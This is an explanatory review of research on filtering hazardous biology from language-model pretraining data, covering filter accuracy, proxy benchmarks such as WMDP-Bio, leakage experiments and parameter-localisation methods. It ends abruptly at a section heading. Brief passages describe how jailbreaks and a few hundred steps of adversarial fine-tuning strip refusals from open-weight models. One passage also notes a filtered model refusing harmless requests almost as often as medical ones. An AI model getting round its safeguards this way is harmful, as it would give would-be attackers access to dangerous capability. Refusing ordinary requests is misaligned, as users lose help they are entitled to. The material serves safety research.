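# Whether AI models can keep or rebuild hazardous knowledge after it is filtered from their training data

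## How hazardous text is removed before training, and how the knowledge could return

Pretraining data filtering means removing selected text from a corpus, the body of writing on which a language model first trains. Developers filter out such things as duplicates and private information. They also filter for safety, because they expect a model that has never read about making biological weapons to be less useful to someone who wants to make one.

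A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During pretraining, a computer feeds the model passages of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. This takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no training in how to deal with users. Developers then fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples, and it learns to refuse requests during this stage.

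### Why filter, when a model can learn to refuse

With most familiar safeguards, a developer trains the model on unfiltered text and then teaches it to decline dangerous requests, which leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, a plain-language summary from a research group that trains and releases open models, explains that refusal training suppresses what the model has learned, whereas filtering keeps the model from learning it, so even a model that never refuses can reveal little.

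Users can get around a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model complies anyway. Anyone who can train the model further can also train it to stop refusing. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude from such attacks that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

A company that keeps its weights private has some protection against this. It can screen questions and answers with separate classifiers, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and fix weaknesses as they appear. None of that works for an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run unmonitored on a private machine. Bengio and colleagues add that a release is irreversible, because the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone adopt it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the full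 paper behind EleutherAI's post, reports that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards for open models within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. Fine-tuning on harmless text can break these safeguards too, so a firm that adapts a model to its own paperwork may remove them by accident.

Developers can also target a model's knowledge without filtering its training data. *Unlearning* is further training meant to suppress a subject in a finished model, though Rathi and Radford report that current methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. In *knowledge localisation*, the developer pretrains the model so that knowledge of a subject is stored in chosen parameters, then deletes those parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of models that learn from protein sequences instead of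 prose, classifies filtering as a pretraining intervention because it prevents a capability from forming. It classifies unlearning and refusal training as post-training interventions.

One weakness of filtering is that someone who has the missing text can train the released model on it, which is called *adversarial fine-tuning*. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) raised this objection early on. The attacker must first find the text, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good hazardous data, more than computing power, would be the bottleneck. They note that a fairly harmless research dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, but concede that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such data relates to the damage it can do.

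### What a filter has to separate

Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning the same science can serve medicine or help someone build a weapon. A developer therefore has to divide a subject into a *forget domain*, which the model should not learn, and a *retain domain*, which it should learn well. Rathi and Radford aim for a model that performs as badly as possible on the forget domain and about as well as an ordinary model on the retain domain.

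Two numbers describe how well a filter removes hazardous text. *Recall* is the share of the hazardous text that the filter catches. *Precision* is the share of the removed text that is hazardous. Suppose a corpus holds a million documents, 1,000 of them hazardous, and a filter removes 5,000 documents, including 950 of the hazardous ones. Its recall is 95% and its precision is 19%. The 50 hazardous documents left in the corpus are the *surviving text*. The filter also removes 4,050 harmless documents, some of which may cover biology that a medical student would ask about.

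A typical classifier gives each document a score, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text. Removing whole documents can also waste useful material, since a long article may contain only two hazardous sentences. For that reason, Rathi and Radford also built filters that work on individual tokens and leave the rest of the article in place.

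Filtering out rude or hateful text has given much less consistent protection than filtering out hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues guess that this is because a tendency, such as abusiveness, requires no precise information, so a model can develop it from almost any text. Scientific facts, by contrast, are exact and appear in only a small part of the corpus.

### Why public experiments use stand-ins

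Almost every public filtering experiment uses a *proxy*, a harmless subject or test in place of the dangerous one. Part of the reason is legal. Bengio and colleagues note that a study of AI help with weapons could breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and that publishing the results could itself spread dangerous information. A proxy also lets researchers release their models and describe their data. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show any measurable skill at truly dangerous tasks, so they filtered out medicine as the forget domain and kept biology as the retain domain.

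The most common proxy test is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024. Academics and technical consultants wrote four-option multiple-choice questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or is a component of the hazardous material, but not the hazardous material itself. The writers removed anything sensitive or under export control.

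The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, reports that WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions and that the four models it compared scored between 78% and 86%. Blind guessing would score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a middling score may reflect very little knowledge of biology. To address this, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others.

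A low score on WMDP-Bio is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues reason that a model that fails the questions probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, whereas a model that passes may still be unable to put the facts together in the right order. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly warns that the chemistry questions do not test whether a model can use its knowledge in a multi-step task. This asymmetry suits filtering research reasonably well, because the researchers hope for low scores.

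Extending the results from the medical proxy to hazardous text is harder to justify, because medicine is an enormous subject and the dangerous literature is small and specialised. A filter that works on medical text might work better or worse on hazardous text, and the proxy experiments cannot show which.

### Three ways for the knowledge to come back

If a developer removed every recipe for hollandaise, the warm sauce of egg yolk, butter and lemon, from a collection of cooking texts, a model trained on the rest could still give a user a good recipe for it.

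The filter may have missed a recipe for hollandaise. Older English cookbooks call it Dutch sauce, so a filter that searched for the word "hollandaise" would have let them through. It might also have let through a novel in which a cook makes the sauce over half a page. The model would then have learned the recipe in the ordinary way, from the text that remained.

Even if a filter removes every recipe for hollandaise, a model might assemble a new one from the remaining text. Pages about mayonnaise explain that egg yolk can hold fat in suspension, pages about custard warn that yolks scramble when they get too hot, and a restaurant review praises the warm, lemony butter sauce on the asparagus. None of these is a recipe, but a reader who had taken in all of them could probably work one out. This is *reconstruction*, which means inferring removed knowledge from texts that are each harmless. The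 model may do this through explicit reasoning while it answers, or it may rely on connections it formed in training. Researchers call it *out-of-context reasoning* when a model draws a conclusion from facts that appeared in its training data but not in the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) asked whether a model could infer censored dangerous knowledge from hints scattered across the remaining documents.

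Finally, the user may have pasted the recipe into the prompt, or the model may have found it with a search tool. In either case, the model is looking the recipe up and only needs to read it, so filtering the training data does not prevent this. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed that filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage.

These routes need different remedies. A better classifier would catch a hollandaise recipe that the filter missed because it was called "Dutch sauce". It would not stop a model from working out the recipe from what it knows about custard and mayonnaise, and the developer could remove that knowledge only by making the model bad at cookery. Filtering the training data also has no effect on what a search engine returns, so the developer would have to control what the model reads or says when in use.

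Filtered knowledge can return when a user supplies it or when a model rebuilds it from what it already knows, and people sometimes have good reason to treat these routes as one. In *UnUnlearning* (2024), Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues imagine a model that has perfectly forgotten what a tiger is. It still has the ideas "cat", "big" and "striped", and it cannot lose "big" and "striped" without also losing zebras. A user who describes a tiger in those terms brings the concept back. They conclude that removing knowledge can never be enough by itself, even if the model never saw it. Their argument is conceptual and includes no experiment. It also combines the two routes, since the user supplies the definition and the model supplies the ideas that make it up. It does not show that a model would arrive at the tiger unprompted.

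It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and think a model has reconstructed knowledge that it learned from surviving text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French even though it was trained on English documents. Those documents contained occasional quoted sentences and other scraps of French, which may well have been enough. Showing that a model rebuilt knowledge requires first ruling out such scraps.

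### Knowing a fact and being able to use it

The knowledge a model recovers is only part of a capability. A person doing difficult laboratory work needs a whole chain of facts, the judgement to choose the next step when something goes wrong, and hands-on skill. WMDP-Bio tests only the facts, one at a time.

The best evidence on the gap between computer-based and laboratory performance comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone through tasks that model a dual-use procedure. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading chatbots of the time, with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with five of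 the 76 without (6.6%). With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that people with chatbots were likely to succeed at about 1.4 times the rate of those without, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect was quite different in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where novices worked only at a computer and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

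In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts of the laboratory trial. They agree that good instructions don't replace practical skill, but they found that the chatbots had also frequently given wrong advice. Models from 2026 do better on the same points. The trial's result therefore reflects both the need for practical skill and the mistakes of mid-2025 models, and the evidence about those mistakes is already out of date.

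Poor judgement seems to be a separate problem from a lack of knowledge. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real, benign laboratory projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. Tests with one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to use it.

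How much a filter achieves therefore depends on the user's expertise. A novice needs every step of the process, so removing a few may be enough to stop them, and recovering a single fact may not help. A trained biologist already has the judgement and practical skill, and may lack only the one piece of information that the filter removed.

### The two open questions

The amount of surviving text needed to teach a model the forget domain depends partly on whether the number of hazardous documents matters or their share of the corpus. In the example above, 50 documents survived out of roughly a million, a share of about 0.005%. If the same filter were run on a similar corpus a hundred times larger, the share would stay the same but the number would rise to 5,000. The filter would protect a model trained on the larger corpus just as well if the share is what matters, but it may fail if the number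 is.

More capable models might be able to rebuild hazardous knowledge from ordinary science, even if no hazardous text survives filtering. One relevant measure is the *compute slowdown*, which is how many times more training compute a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one on the forget domain. If larger models were rebuilding the missing knowledge, the slowdown should shrink as model size increases.

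## Three views of what filtering can achieve

Researchers disagree about how likely filtered knowledge is to return, and by which route. O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford expect a good filter to leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) argue that the text a filter misses will matter more as models grow. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the AI company Anthropic, and several writers on AI safety forums think that capable models will recover the knowledge however clean their training text is.

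The groups holding these views overlap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists most of the objections to filtering as unsolved problems. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the best-known evidence for filtering.

### Lasting ignorance

The case for filtering runs roughly as follows:

1. Precise technical knowledge reaches a model from a small part of its training text.
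2. A filter can remove most of that part and leave nearly everything else.
3. A model that never read the text lacks the knowledge, so neither a jailbreak nor the loss of its refusals will bring it out.
4. An attacker can restore the knowledge only by finding the missing text and training the model on it.
5. A developer with a poor classifier can make up for its mistakes by removing more text.

If all this is right, an imperfect filter is enough to produce ignorance that lasts.

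Premise 5 is the least obvious. Rathi and Radford reason that an aggressive filter removes a larger proportion of the hazardous text than of the harmless text. It removes nearly all of the forget domain and much of the neighbouring science, but a large enough model can learn that science from what is left. Their more aggressive filters also made the models somewhat worse at everything. O'Brien and colleagues are less worried about mistakes in filtering, which they regard as an engineering problem and not an inherent limit.

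Rathi and Radford concede a gap in premise 2. A developer wants to remove the text that makes a model more capable in a hazardous subject, but a classifier detects text that is *about* the subject. Some passages may contribute to a dangerous skill without containing obviously dangerous knowledge, and those would pass the filter.

How long a filtered model lacks the hazardous knowledge depends on premise 4. Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. His claim goes further than the premises. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* found that anyone who had the removed sequences could reverse the filtering with few resources, even in the largest model it studied.

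### Why knowledge might differ from propensities

Premise 1 is a claim about knowledge only. O'Brien and colleagues proposed it to explain conflicting results about filtering. Maini and colleagues had filtered toxic and harmful content out of a corpus, trained models on the rest and taught them to behave safely. Some attacks worked better on these models than on models trained on the full corpus. Maini's group suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. But filtering out hazardous biology did not backfire, as it should have if this were true of every subject.

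O'Brien and colleagues therefore apply the explanation only to *propensities*, which include writing abusive text, trying to comply with harmful requests, and following a particular set of principles. They speculate that propensities, unlike technical work, don't require exact facts.

Some of what Rathi and Radford observed fits the hypothesis. After they hid medical tokens during pretraining, their model learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did. They suggest that the model only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. A model can't recognise toxic writing that way, because the words in most insults also appear in the harmless sentences it was trained on. But a model whose training data had whole medical documents removed learned the task badly and refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

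Casper and colleagues report that, in studies so far, filtering gives durable protection when a developer removes an entire field of science or engineering, but not when the target is a niche topic. Premise 1 implies the opposite, since a niche topic takes up fewer documents. Perhaps a model that knows the surrounding field needs very little help to fill in the missing topic, which would support Wei. Casper and colleagues also leave open what happens when the harmful and useful forms of a skill are closely intertwined, as in attacking and defending computer systems.

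### Small leaks

Shilov and colleagues accept that filtering works better than trying to make a finished model forget. Their worry is about what happens to imperfect filters as models grow:

1. Developers cannot label an enormous corpus perfectly, because good labels are expensive, hazardous passages turn up inside harmless documents, and much of the science is dual-use.
2. Some hazardous text will therefore survive, unless the developer also throws away a lot of useful text.
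3. Larger models learn more from each example.
4. The number of documents it takes to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and corpora grow.
5. A filter that was accurate enough for one model may therefore be too leaky for a larger one.

They conclude that developers need a method that still works when the classifier misses things.

Both sides accept premise 3 but draw opposite conclusions from it. Rathi and Radford rely on large models to learn harmless science from the little text about it that an aggressive filter leaves in. Shilov and colleagues fear that such models will also learn the hazardous subject from the few hazardous texts that the filter misses. A large model presumably does both, so the result depends on how much of each kind of text remains. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the fear may prove justified. They describe a possible "U-shaped" pattern, in which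 filtering becomes more effective as models grow, then less effective once models can pick up a dangerous capability from a handful of surviving samples.

Premise 4 is the weakest. It comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a corpus to change how a model behaves. Those documents are designed for that purpose, whereas the text that survives filtering is just what the filter missed. Changing one behaviour may also take far fewer examples than teaching a subject.

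Shilov and colleagues propose a form of knowledge localisation as a remedy. Before training, they reserve a small group of parameters for the knowledge to be removed. Text that the classifier confidently labels as hazardous changes only these parameters. When the model trains on text confidently labelled as harmless, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text without a confident label trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

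This can work even when some text on a subject is not labelled, because of an effect called *absorption*. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mainly those parameters, so deleting them removes most of what the model learned from it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues later built a version called GRAM, which has a separate removable module for each of several subjects. A company could train one model, give a vetted biosecurity laboratory a copy with the virology module, and give everyone else a copy without it.

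Localisation also has drawbacks. Shilov and colleagues found that their method slowed general learning slightly. They tested it on small models with harmless stand-in subjects, and they present the results as a proof of concept. Absorption would do little to prevent reconstruction, because a model that can work out hazardous knowledge from ordinary science can do so with the parameters that the developer keeps.

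### Safeguards at the point of use

The most sceptical view starts from the observation that no dangerous technique was in anyone's library until somebody invented it. Put together from Wei's argument and those of the forum writers, it goes like this:

1. People once worked out the dangerous techniques from science that did not include them.
2. A model that is useful to scientists has much of the same science and some ability to reason with it, so a sufficiently capable one could work them out again.
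3. A model with search tools may not have to, because it can do research.
4. To prevent both, a developer would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model lost much of its scientific value.
5. Safeguards that check what goes into a model and what comes out can work however the model came by the knowledge.

So developers should put their effort into safeguards that operate while people are using the model.

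Wei grants that filtering has an advantage other safeguards lack, because a model without the hazardous knowledge would not help even an attacker who stole its weights. But he reports that narrow filters achieved little in Anthropic's trials, although *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier trial at the company more favourably. Wei does not rule out filtering subjects with few beneficial uses.

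The forum writers add that a user can describe the missing thing without naming it. If hollandaise were filtered out, a user could still ask for a warm, thick sauce of egg yolk and butter. The writers also point out that the news reports, fiction and general science in an ordinary corpus contain many traces of whatever the filter removed, which might make reconstructing the knowledge easier than inventing it was. One writer argues that even if the filter were perfect, an agent could still reach the knowledge by searching and reasoning, so the developer would need to monitor the agent or train it not to help. The writer concludes that a developer who could do either reliably would not need the filter.

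That last step relies heavily on the monitoring. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes safeguards of the kind Wei prefers and acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. If the classifiers sometimes fail, it is useful if the model behind them has less hazardous knowledge. Premise 5 doesn't help with an open-weight model, because its users can leave the classifiers out. Wei writes about a company that keeps its weights private, while O'Brien and colleagues write mainly about developers who publish theirs, and this explains a good part of their disagreement.

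Premise 1 is true, but the people who first worked these things out had laboratories, money and years of trial and error. A model could in principle repeat their work, but we can't infer from this how soon it will be able to or how much it will cost.

Premise 3 has become stronger. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger from search tools, arguing that a person could use the same tools without the model. One co-author has since abandoned that argument after finding that the agents of 2026 greatly help even people who already have the relevant skills. The co-author now expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

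### The reply: reconstruction takes effort and leaves traces

Defenders of filtering can accept that a capable model might rebuild the missing knowledge and still think filtering is worthwhile. A comment on the post by Roland and colleagues gives the example of someone who gives a model a great deal of virology and has it derive dangerous instructions. The model must process perhaps millions of extra tokens, which takes computing power. A developer that runs the model itself can also inspect the material and step in before any instructions appear.

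Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a model that remembers an answer can give it in a line, whereas a model that has to work it out may need to write pages of reasoning about the forbidden subject. Those pages give a classifier much more text to examine and make it harder for a user to disguise the request.

The extra effort burdens anyone, including a person who runs an open-weight model at home, while the extra visibility helps only if someone is watching and the model reasons in writing. How much protection the effort gives depends on its size, and an obstacle that an attacker can overcome in an afternoon gives little.

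### What would change each side's mind

The most straightforward dispute is over how much hazardous text survives filtering. Experts could check a sample of a filtered corpus for hazardous documents, and researchers could then train models with known amounts of such text left in. If models with a realistic amount did no better on the forget domain than models with none, Shilov and colleagues would have less reason to worry. If a small amount restored much of the missing ability, O'Brien and colleagues could no longer treat filter mistakes as a routine engineering problem.

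A different experiment is needed to test whether the number or the share of hazardous documents matters. Researchers would train models of several sizes on growing corpora, once with a fixed number of hazardous documents and once with a fixed share. If large models learned as much as small ones from the fixed number, filters would have to become more accurate with every generation of models, as Shilov and colleagues say. If models learned less from it as the corpus grew, a filter with today's accuracy could keep working. The documents should be ordinary writing on the subject, because text designed to manipulate a model would not resolve the doubt about premise 4.

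To test whether a model can learn a subject from harmless training text alone, researchers need a subject they have invented or one whose every direct trace they can remove from the data. Casper and colleagues list this question as open, along with how much harmless text it would take and how the answer changes with scale. If a model learned the subject anyway, that would undermine the first premise of the case for filtering. It would also be a problem for localisation, because there would be no missed document to absorb. If large models repeatedly failed to learn the subject, the sceptics would have to rely on what models can do while in use.

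The natural test of reasoning in use is to give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tools and the same long, realistic task. Casper and colleagues knew of no such direct test in large models. They found it intuitive that the filtered model would do worse, because human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field. A large and persistent gap would count against Wei's view that tools make filtering brittle. If the filtered model caught up after a little reading, filtering would offer little protection against anyone with an internet connection.

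In publicly tested models, filtering has tended to have a larger effect as model size increases, which supports Rathi and Radford's view. A reversal in much larger models would support their critics, but researchers would also need to train a model on text with no leaks at all to tell which critics were right. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that the gap widened because unfiltered models improved faster, while filtered models also improved somewhat on the proteins they had not seen. A filtered model can therefore become more capable of harm even as it falls further behind an unfiltered one.

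Finally, a developer could test how broad a filter must be by removing progressively more biology from the training data. At each step, it would measure how well the model did on realistic hazardous tasks and on legitimate research. Wei would have reason to reconsider if the hazardous ability collapsed while the model was still a good research assistant. If it collapsed only after the model had lost most of its biology, a company with private weights would have little reason to filter. A developer of open-weight models might still accept the loss, because users could remove any other safeguard.

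## How much hazardous text passes a filter, and what it does to the model

Whether leaks matter depends on how much hazardous text a real filter leaves in the corpus and how much a model learns from it. The best-documented filter for hazardous biology is the one O'Brien and colleagues built for their *Deep Ignorance* models. It works on English web text and targets the kind of biology that WMDP-Bio tests.

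### The Deep Ignorance filter

The filter first checks every document against a keyword blocklist, and a small language model then reviews the flagged documents.

O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist from the scientific papers that accompany WMDP-Bio, 24,453 on the proxy subject and 66,360 on general biology. They had an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick technical terms out of the proxy papers and then judge each term again on its own. They dropped terms that appeared too often in the general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, and the search flags any document that contains at least two of them. It flagged 8.42% of the pretraining corpus, about 35 million of its 410 million documents.

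The reviewing model is a classifier called ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It reads a long document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above a low threshold, 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last stage of training, which uses more scientific text, the search flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier cleared nearly half of them. The search and the classifier together added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

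O'Brien and colleagues' "strong filter" omits the classifier and removes everything the keyword search flags. The 8.42% therefore comes from a keyword list alone. So do the filter's best-known accuracy figures, a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02%, although Shilov and colleagues cite them as a classifier's.

The 98% recall figure describes only how well the keyword list recognises scientific papers and close copies of them. It does not cover web pages on the same subject that contain fewer than two of the terms. Of the 10,809 proxy documents in the test, 9,782 were scientific papers or versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The other 1,027 came from the web, but O'Brien and colleagues had drawn them from documents that the keyword search had already flagged, so the search was bound to catch them. Accordingly, the list missed about 194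 documents with or without these web pages in the test. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure recall on the training corpus itself, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They infer that recall was high from their models' low scores.

The precision figure does not apply to the web either, because more than a third of the test documents were proxy documents, a far higher proportion than any web corpus would have. If one web document in a thousand were hazardous and the list caught 98% of them, only about one in 86 of the removed documents would be hazardous. Samples of the removed text suggest that false alarms were common. Even with the classifier's review, the filter removed a news item about oil prices and an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament, both of which mention Covid, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

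### What a filter misses

A document about something else may contain a hazardous passage. Rathi and Radford measured how often this happens with medicine in a corpus of educational web pages. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, but their document classifier marked only 18% as medical. A filter that removes whole documents would therefore have left some medical wording in well over half of the corpus. Often this was only a word or two, but in 37% of all documents, more than a tenth of the text was medical. Hazardous biology is much rarer than medicine, so fewer harmless pages would contain any.

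GPT-2 learned some French from passages in English documents, an early sign that a model can learn from the small amounts of text a filter misses. In one document, a speaker says in English that he is not the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is no imbecile. Any sensible language filter would class that page as English. Yet researchers could get basic French out of the model by giving it suitable context in the prompt. This is only weak evidence about hazardous knowledge, because a few dozen common words and sentence patterns, many of them shared with English, are enough for basic French, while a few dozen sentences from a technical field's literature would not give a model a basic command of the field.

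A filter built on English can also fail on other languages. A page in Korean will contain few of the 6,178 terms. The classifier was trained only on English, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why it removed some harmless French translation exercises. Since their corpus was almost all English, their results don't show how much hazardous text would get through in a multilingual one.

Unusual wording is harder to plan for. Someone who explains a technique in everyday language or internet forum slang may use one or none of the listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues saw a related risk in their classifier, which had been trained almost entirely on scientific papers, so they added the lectures, exams and articles to its training examples. The rewriting varied the format, but a lecture made from a paper will usually keep much of the paper's vocabulary.

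### How the surviving text adds up

The amount of surviving text follows from three numbers:

surviving tokens = corpus size × hazardous share × (1 − recall)

If 0.1% of a 500-billion-token corpus, about the size O'Brien and colleagues used, is hazardous, it contains 500 million hazardous tokens. A filter with 98% recall would miss 10 million of them. With the same hazardous share and recall, 300 million would remain in a 15-trillion-token corpus. To reduce that to 10 million, the developer would need a recall of about 99.93%, which means missing one hazardous token in 1,500 instead of one in 50.

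The 0.1% figure is an assumption, and the share of truly dangerous material is probably much lower. Recall is also uncertain. If the filter caught 90% of the hazardous text in ordinary web pages, 50 million tokens of that text would remain in the smaller corpus.

For comparison, the 24,453 proxy papers come to roughly 150 million tokens. Ten million surviving tokens would be a fifteenth of that, and 300 million would be twice as much. But the surviving text is unlikely to resemble a collection of papers. Text full of technical terms is the easiest to catch, so much of what survives would be passing mentions, news reports and repetitions of the same few facts. Complete papers might still survive if they are in a language the filter can't process.

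### Labelling errors in the medical experiments

Rathi and Radford directly tested how much a filter's mistakes matter. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They used educational web pages because even their largest models learned too little medicine from ordinary ones.

To label single tokens, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into many features, some of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter". Running this tool on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small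 classifier to imitate it.

They then filtered tokens in two ways. With *loss masking*, the model reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With *removal*, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them.

Both methods work better than removing whole documents. When Rathi and Radford filtered out between 3% and 50% of all tokens, token filtering did less damage to a model's knowledge of biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. In the largest models, the compute slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. In one pair of sample answers to a question about how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model confused a cold with cold weather but also listed coughing, sneezing and congestion. The model trained with token removal defined a cold as "a lack of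 heat" and listed no symptoms. The document-filtered model had probably learned the symptoms from medical sentences in documents that the filter kept.

To imitate a worse classifier, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their best classifier's labels, so that some medical tokens stayed in the training data and some harmless ones were removed. They trained a new series of models at each level of error. The best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder on about 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its labels would raise this to about 19%. The compute slowdown fell steeply with the first added errors and then levelled off. A small rise in errors therefore removed much of a good filter's effect but made little difference to a poor one. One would expect this if a model learns the most from the first few sentences it sees on a subject.

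Random flips leave single words scattered through the corpus, but a real filter tends to miss whole kinds of text, such as every page in some language. A model might learn more from the medical words in a hundred complete pages than from the same number of medical words scattered individually. The curve for hazardous text may therefore be steeper or shallower than this one.

Rathi and Radford tested their remedy, more aggressive filtering, on models of up to 521 million parameters. Among the models that were large enough, the more text they removed, the worse the models became at medicine relative to their other abilities, which also declined somewhat. They conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter, but in this test they varied the threshold of their best classifier.

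In another comparison, classifiers of different quality each removed 20% of the tokens, and the better classifiers still made better filters. A developer with a poor classifier can make up for some of its mistakes, but has to remove more text to get the same result. Poor training labels don't always produce a poor classifier. Token classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's labels ended up more accurate than the weaker classifier, though document classifiers ended up less accurate.

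Filtering also works less well when it starts late. Rathi and Radford found that it was about ten times less effective when they began 40% of the way through training. A developer therefore can't save money by filtering only the last and most carefully chosen part of the training data.

### Spanish stories that the filter missed

Shilov and colleagues wanted to control exactly how much forget text a filter missed, so they chose a forget domain whose text could be labeled with certainty. They used a language model to translate all of TinyStories, a large set of simple English children's stories, into Spanish. They then trained models of up to 64 million parameters that were meant to learn English but not Spanish.

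The experiment measured *forget loss*, the model's average error when it predicts Spanish text, so a high forget loss means poor Spanish. With ordinary filtering, forget loss fell quickly once the filter missed even a few of the Spanish stories. A filter that missed 1% left about 7 million Spanish tokens in the corpus, and a model trained on that corpus was noticeably better at Spanish than one trained on none.

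Spanish in children's stories may be unusually easy to learn from the fraction that a filter misses. The stories constantly repeat a small vocabulary, so 1% of them covers much of the language that the test requires. Many facts in a technical literature appear only once or twice, so a filter that catches 99% of it would remove most of those facts from the training data.

### How gradient masking works

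Shilov and colleagues call their form of knowledge localisation Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In each layer of the bilingual model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to each other, and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units, which process each word further.

When a model trains on a passage, the computer calculates a *gradient*, which specifies how to adjust each parameter to predict the passage better. Ordinary training applies all the adjustments. When a passage has a confident Spanish label, SGTM still uses the whole model to predict it and calculates the full gradient, but applies only the adjustments to the reserved parameters. When a passage has a confident English label, SGTM sets the reserved parameters themselves to zero during the prediction.

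The Spanish stories that the labels missed train the whole model, so they could teach Spanish to the permanent parameters, which remain after the developer deletes the reserved ones. Absorption is supposed to limit this. To check, Shilov and colleagues turned off the masking in a trained model and measured how strongly new stories would change each group of parameters. Spanish stories would mostly change the reserved parameters, and English stories would mostly change the permanent ones. This explains only part of the result, because Spanish stories would still change the permanent parameters almost as strongly as English stories would. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

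They also measured how much Spanish got through. They first trained ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which showed how good a model's Spanish is after a given number of Spanish tokens. They could then place each SGTM model on that scale and calculate its *leakage*:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ Spanish tokens that the labels missed

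When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. It ended up with as much knowledge of Spanish as an ordinary model would gain from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. With ordinary filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when the labels missed up to 40% of the Spanish text.

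Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues find this encouraging, since they expect ordinary filters to need ever greater accuracy as models grow. But the range is narrow, and the largest model is tiny by current standards. Leakage is a ratio, so the total amount of hazardous knowledge a model learns can still rise. If 300 million hazardous tokens escaped the labels in a very large corpus, a model with 1% leakage would learn as much from them as from 3 million hazardous tokens in ordinary training.

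When the labels missed 1% of the Spanish, the SGTM model's Spanish was almost as poor as if a perfect filter had removed all Spanish from the training data. But its English was also worse, only about as good as that of an ordinary filtered model 80% of the way through training.

### Biology in Wikipedia

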